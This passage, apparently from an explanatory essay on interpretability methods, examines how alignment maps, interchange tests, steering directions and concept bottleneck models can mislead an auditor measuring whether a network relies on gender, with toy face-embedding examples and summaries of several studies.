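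The construction relies heavily on the second assumption, that every input has its own activations. The activations therefore identify the input, and $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. For each input, it writes the value of the algorithm's variable into the chosen coordinate and keeps all other information about the input in a spare one. A swap then creates combinations that no input produces. $\phi$ doesn't have to treat these combinations naturally, so it can send each one to activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues build the map this way one layer at a time, and they compare the result to an extreme form of overfitting.

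A face embedding can't strictly meet the second assumption. A photograph of 112 × 112 pixels takes up about 37,600 bytes at one byte per colour value, while an embedding of 512 numbers takes up about 2,000 at four bytes per number, so some pictures must share an embedding. But the photographs in a realistic test set can all have different embeddings, and the lookup table only has to cover those photographs to pass the test.

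An algorithm can match the toy network misleadingly even without a lookup table. Suppose the network's output is $y = l$, so it ignores face shape. The algorithm could work out the person's gender $G$ (1 for female), then whether the hair length is typical for that gender ($T$, 1 for yes), and output 1 if $G$ and $T$ are equal.

| | $G$ | $T$ | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
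| Short-haired man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-haired man | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short-haired woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-haired woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the alignment map's first coordinate is $s$, and its second is $l$ if $s$ is above 0.5 and $1 - l$ otherwise. If we copy a woman's gender into the run of a short-haired man, his coordinates change from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. Mapping these back gives $s = 1$ and $l = 1$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, and it matches the network on every other swap. Under this map, a network that ignores face shape perfectly implements an algorithm that relies on gender.

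The map has this effect because it holds the typicality of the hair fixed instead of its length. An alignment map therefore determines both which activations count as gender and what it means to hold everything else fixed. The second is the same choice we faced in deciding which woman is most similar to a given man.

### How flexible maps perform in practice

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. In one task, they trained a small three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of objects were both matching or both mismatched, which it did almost perfectly. They then compared the network with several algorithms, using three kinds of map: the simplest, which left the units as they were, a linear map, and a reversible neural network.

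For the two algorithms that compare pairs, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with the non-linear map but dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer keeps those comparisons as separate variables in that layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. But no map got much above 50% for a third algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, so the maps that the theorem guarantees can be hard to find.

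The other task used language models from the Pythia family. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later has Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses one accordingly. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes, although only the two larger models learned the task. The match was perfect at every size when the models had random weights.

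The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map was nearly perfectly accurate before, during and after the period when the model learned the task, so its accuracy was no evidence of what the model had learned. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they can learn part of the task too.

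### What would justify a simpler map

Requiring $\phi$ to be linear rules out the theorem's lookup tables, so a high score on the swap test is informative again. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe the network encodes the concept linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. Using the swap test to support that belief would be circular, because choosing a linear $\phi$ already assumes it.

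The toy network $y = l$ also shows that even a linear map can be misleading. If the coordinates are $s$ and $l - s$, copying a woman's $s$ into a man's run raises the output by 1, because of the same cancellation that caused problems for definitions of proxy use.

The linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested are more restricted because they keep the coordinates at right angles. If the first coordinate is $s$, the second must be $l$ (or $-l$), and copying $s$ has no effect. But which coordinates are at right angles depends on what the network stores in its two units. A network that stored $s$ and $l - s$ and added them would match this network's output for every photograph, but under the same restriction gender would have an effect of 1.

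Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They compare it to an older puzzle in the philosophy of mind, in which a loose enough mapping makes almost any physical system implement any computation. They think a strange map still gives real control over the network, at least in principle, so they are willing to call the match an implementation, though it may lack explanatory value. Researchers observe only a sample of a network's behaviour, and usually want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. A map that follows how the network works is more likely to predict this than one made to fit the sample.

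This gives a reason to prefer some maps over others without assuming linearity from the start. Results from the name task support it, since Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps had low accuracy on sentences with names missing from the maps' training data. Linear maps have done better. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the comparisons in a network trained on the matching task, and that variables found with linear maps have helped to predict how models handle unfamiliar versions of a task. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. They expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of network and task.

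For faces, an auditor could train the map on photographs of some people and hairstyles, then test it on photographs of others taken with different cameras. A map that had memorised its training photographs would probably fail this test. But the two maps for $y = l$, one holding hair length fixed and the other holding its typicality fixed, are both correct for every photograph in the toy population, so she could not choose between them by testing on new photographs from that population.

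### An effect through a dormant pathway

A linear map can also pass the test by activating a normally dormant pathway in the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such an edit can make a model behave as if a feature had changed. The edit also draws on a part of the activations that has no influence on the output.

Two changes to the toy network show how this happens. Let the output be $y = l + q$, where $q$ is a new unit that is 0 for every photograph. Face shape $s$ still varies with gender but doesn't affect the output. We choose a direction that weights $s$ and $q$ equally. A woman has $(s, q) = (1, 0)$ and a man has $(0, 0)$. If we move the man to the woman's position along this direction and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged, he ends up at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The output rises by 0.5, the same amount as when we copied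 $s$ in the original network.

The edit changes the output only because the direction includes both $s$ and $q$. It uses the difference in $s$ between the two people to switch on $q$, which is 0 for every photograph. Copying $s$ alone would change nothing because the output ignores it, and copying $q$ alone would change nothing because both people have the same value.

Makelov and colleagues conclude only that researchers need more evidence before calling a direction faithful to the network's own computation, not that they should give up such edits. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the technical definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps.

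In the rewritten toy network, a check for illusions that rejected any direction containing a component the output does not depend on would reject the right answer. The direction for face shape weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ equally, although the output does not depend on $u_2$. Copying a long-haired woman's position along this direction into a short-haired man's run correctly raises the output by 0.5. Copying only $u_1$ raises it by 1, because $u_1$ also contains hair length. Including $u_2$ therefore helps separate face shape from hair length.

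An auditor can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the part that drives the output varies among real photographs. In this example, $u_1$ varies and $q$ doesn't. In a real network, the difference will often be a matter of degree.

### A gender direction that passed its tests

Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, described in an AI Alignment Forum post a search for a gender direction in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 4,096 activations per word at each layer. If a direction captures gender, copying the activations' position along it from "but her favorite color is" into "but his favorite color is" should make the model continue as it would for "her". Fabien trained the direction to do this by minimising the difference between the two sets of predictions over many sentence pairs.

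The training sentences were simple, such as "She took" leading to "her". The resulting direction also worked on harder sentences, including ones that link gender to favourite colours or to dancing and fighting. It worked on French sentences too, although all the training sentences were in English. Directions from ordinary probes did badly, while RLACE, an existing concept-erasure method, did nearly as well as the new method.

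Fabien noted two weaknesses of the test. It doesn't penalise a direction for carrying more than gender, so a direction that copied everything would get a perfect score. It also uses handwritten sentences, which can't show how the direction will behave elsewhere. As partial checks, Fabien measured side effects on sentences about politics and facts, and found that the direction worked only in the middle layers. Success in the first or last layers could have come from just swapping one word for another.

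According to a later correction to the post, the method worked much less well on ordinary web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, although removing the average difference between the two versions still worked reasonably well. The correction also reports that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests. In a comment, Fabien added that RLACE gave different results from run to run, so the new method's small lead over it might have been luck.

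Passing a swap test on new sentences, even in a new language, was therefore not enough to show that a hidden variable stood for the concept. Geiger and colleagues advise researchers to rely on generalisation, but this works only if they test a wide enough range of inputs. The French sentences may have had more in common with the training sentences than ordinary English text did.

### Three reasons for a weak effect

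Even a direction that stands for gender may have a large effect on one input and almost none on another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such differences in language models by splitting the effect into three factors. They measure how much a concept shows in the output by the total probability of the words that express it. For a small push $v$ added to the activations, the change in that probability is approximately

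$$\sigma(Jv) \times \sigma(r) \times \text{corr}(r, Jv).$$

Here $Jv$ lists the change in score for every possible next word, and $r$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, measures how much room the sentence leaves for the concept. If the concept's words have a total probability of $P$, it equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when $P$ is 50% but only 0.1 when $P$ is 1%. With the probabilities that Vig and colleagues found for GPT-2 after "The nurse said that", responsiveness is about 0.42 for "she" and 0.17 for "he". The third factor, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others. (It is unrelated to the alignment map.)

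Shafran and Geva tested this on four language models and 50 concepts. When one factor was low and the others were high, the effect usually fell sharply, by 84% for low capacity and 95% for low responsiveness. With low alignment, the push could make the concept's words less likely. The best direction for a concept also varied between texts. When they moved one text's best direction to a different text, it achieved at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction there.

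An auditor who steers along one gender vector and finds no average effect can't conclude that gender doesn't affect the model's output. The vector may point the wrong way for many of the inputs, or the sentences may leave little room for the output to change. The second explanation doesn't apply directly to face embeddings, which have no vocabulary, but a gender direction from one set of photographs could still fit another set badly.

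Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. These "causal probes" improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. They should be useful for controlling a model but are less suitable for estimating how much it relies on gender, because choosing directions for their influence on the output makes a large effect more likely.

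### Finding concepts from behaviour

All of these methods start with a concept the researcher has chosen. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes working backwards from the model's behaviour, on the assumption that few concepts need to change at a time.

Suppose a language model reads short biographies and estimates whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For medium-income occupations such as accounting, it gives men a higher probability than women. This creates four classes of behaviour: high income, medium income and male, medium income and female, and low income. Changing only a person's gender moves them between the two medium-income classes. Other pairs of classes differ only in occupation.

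The method learns a short list of numbers from the model's activations. The numbers must predict the class of behaviour, and for each pair of classes, some examples must differ in just one number. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues prove that the list then matches the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. They assume that for each concept, there is some pair of classes between which only that concept has to change, and that the concepts affect behaviour in a roughly linear way. Without the first assumption, the learned numbers could mix gender with occupation.

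They tested this on real biographies but simulated the model's answers, so they knew the true concepts. With activations from Llama 3.1, their method scored 0.86 for disentanglement, where 1 means each number captures only one concept. Without the rule about single changes, it scored 0.05. The two most useful features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.49 at best, though nobody had trained the autoencoder to predict these answers.

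The simulation was built to satisfy the assumption, and Goyal, Daumé and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify in a real model. The assumption fails even for the toy network $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$, if we treat each output value as a class. Changing either the face shape or the hair length moves a short-haired man from 0 to 0.5, so neither is the one concept that has to change. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the four kinds of people would have four different outputs, and the assumption would hold. Whether behaviour is enough to separate the concepts can therefore depend on a small difference in the weights.

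### Networks with a labelled gender unit

Another option is to build the network with a unit for gender, so that nobody has to search for one. A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts, such as gender, age and smiling, from the pixels, and then computes its output from those predictions. An auditor can then overwrite the gender unit.

People overwrite units for two purposes. When the model gets a concept wrong, such as by mistaking a man for a woman, an expert may correct the unit in the hope of improving the final prediction. An auditor may instead set the unit to a value she knows is false to see how the output changes.

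A unit labeled with one concept can also encode others. Its value is usually a probability between 0 and 1, and the exact number can carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a gender unit is 1 for long-haired women, 0.9 for short-haired women, 0.1 for long-haired men and 0 for short-haired men. Rounding the value always gives the right gender, but later layers can also use the exact value to determine hair length. Changing a long-haired woman's value from 1 to 0 then gives her the value of a short-haired man, so the measured effect of gender includes the effect of hair length.

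*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) trains the later part of its model on the true labels instead of the predicted ones to reduce leakage. But it represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, because single numbers can lower accuracy. The network computes both lists from the photograph, so they could carry information about the photograph besides the concept.

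They object to ordinary bottleneck models mainly because these treat concepts as independent of each other and as direct causes of the output. For example, overwriting "smoking" in a model of insurance premiums leaves the person's other health conditions unchanged. Their own model learns a graph of which concepts to predict from which others, so overwriting one concept also changes those that depend on it. The graph describes the model's reasoning, which needn't match how the world works. A model might infer smoking from lung cancer, in which case overwriting "smoking" would leave "lung cancer" unchanged.

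### Questions that labelled concepts can't settle

Even without leakage, knowing the concepts and the formula may not be enough to answer a "what if" question. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim call a class of models causally interpretable for such a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observed data also agree on the answer. They proved that bottleneck models don't meet this condition in general.

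Their example is a model that labels a face attractive if the person smiles or has high cheekbones. Smiling can itself raise the cheekbones. In the data, 60% of people who smile have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of those who don't. Would a smiling man with high cheekbones still be labelled attractive if he hadn't smiled? He would if his cheekbones stayed high, and the data are consistent with different probabilities of this:

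- If his cheekbones without a smile are unrelated to his cheekbones with one, the probability is 0.3. (Hwang and colleagues give 0.2, but their own figures imply 0.3.)
- If everyone who has high cheekbones without smiling also has them when smiling, the probability is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$.

We know the model's formula exactly, so the uncertainty is about the man's face. If we overwrite the smile and leave the cheekbones unchanged, the model certainly still labels him attractive. So a bottleneck model without leakage can give a definite direct effect, but the effect of everything that would follow from the change remains uncertain.

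Hwang and colleagues also proved when the full question can be answered from observed data. The model may use the concept in question, but nothing that the concept influences. If a model labels attractiveness from smiling and gender, the question about smiling can be answered, provided that smiling doesn't affect gender. The question can never be answered this way for a network that works directly from the pixels, because every concept affects the picture. Someone who could produce the right altered photograph could still answer it by running the network on that photograph.

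Leaving out concepts usually lowers accuracy. Hwang and colleagues showed this on pictures of coloured digits with a bar at the top, where the digit influences the bar. The model that used all three features was the most accurate, but its estimates of the effect of changing the digit were far from the truth. A model that ignored the bar was less accurate, but its estimates were correct.

For gender, this could severely limit which features a model can use. In Hwang and colleagues' diagram, gender and smiling are correlated but neither affects the other, so a model may use both and still be used to answer questions about gender. In the causal model of Bjøru and colleagues, gender affects smiling, so a model that uses both could not be used to answer those questions. If gender also influences hair and makeup, the model can't use those either.
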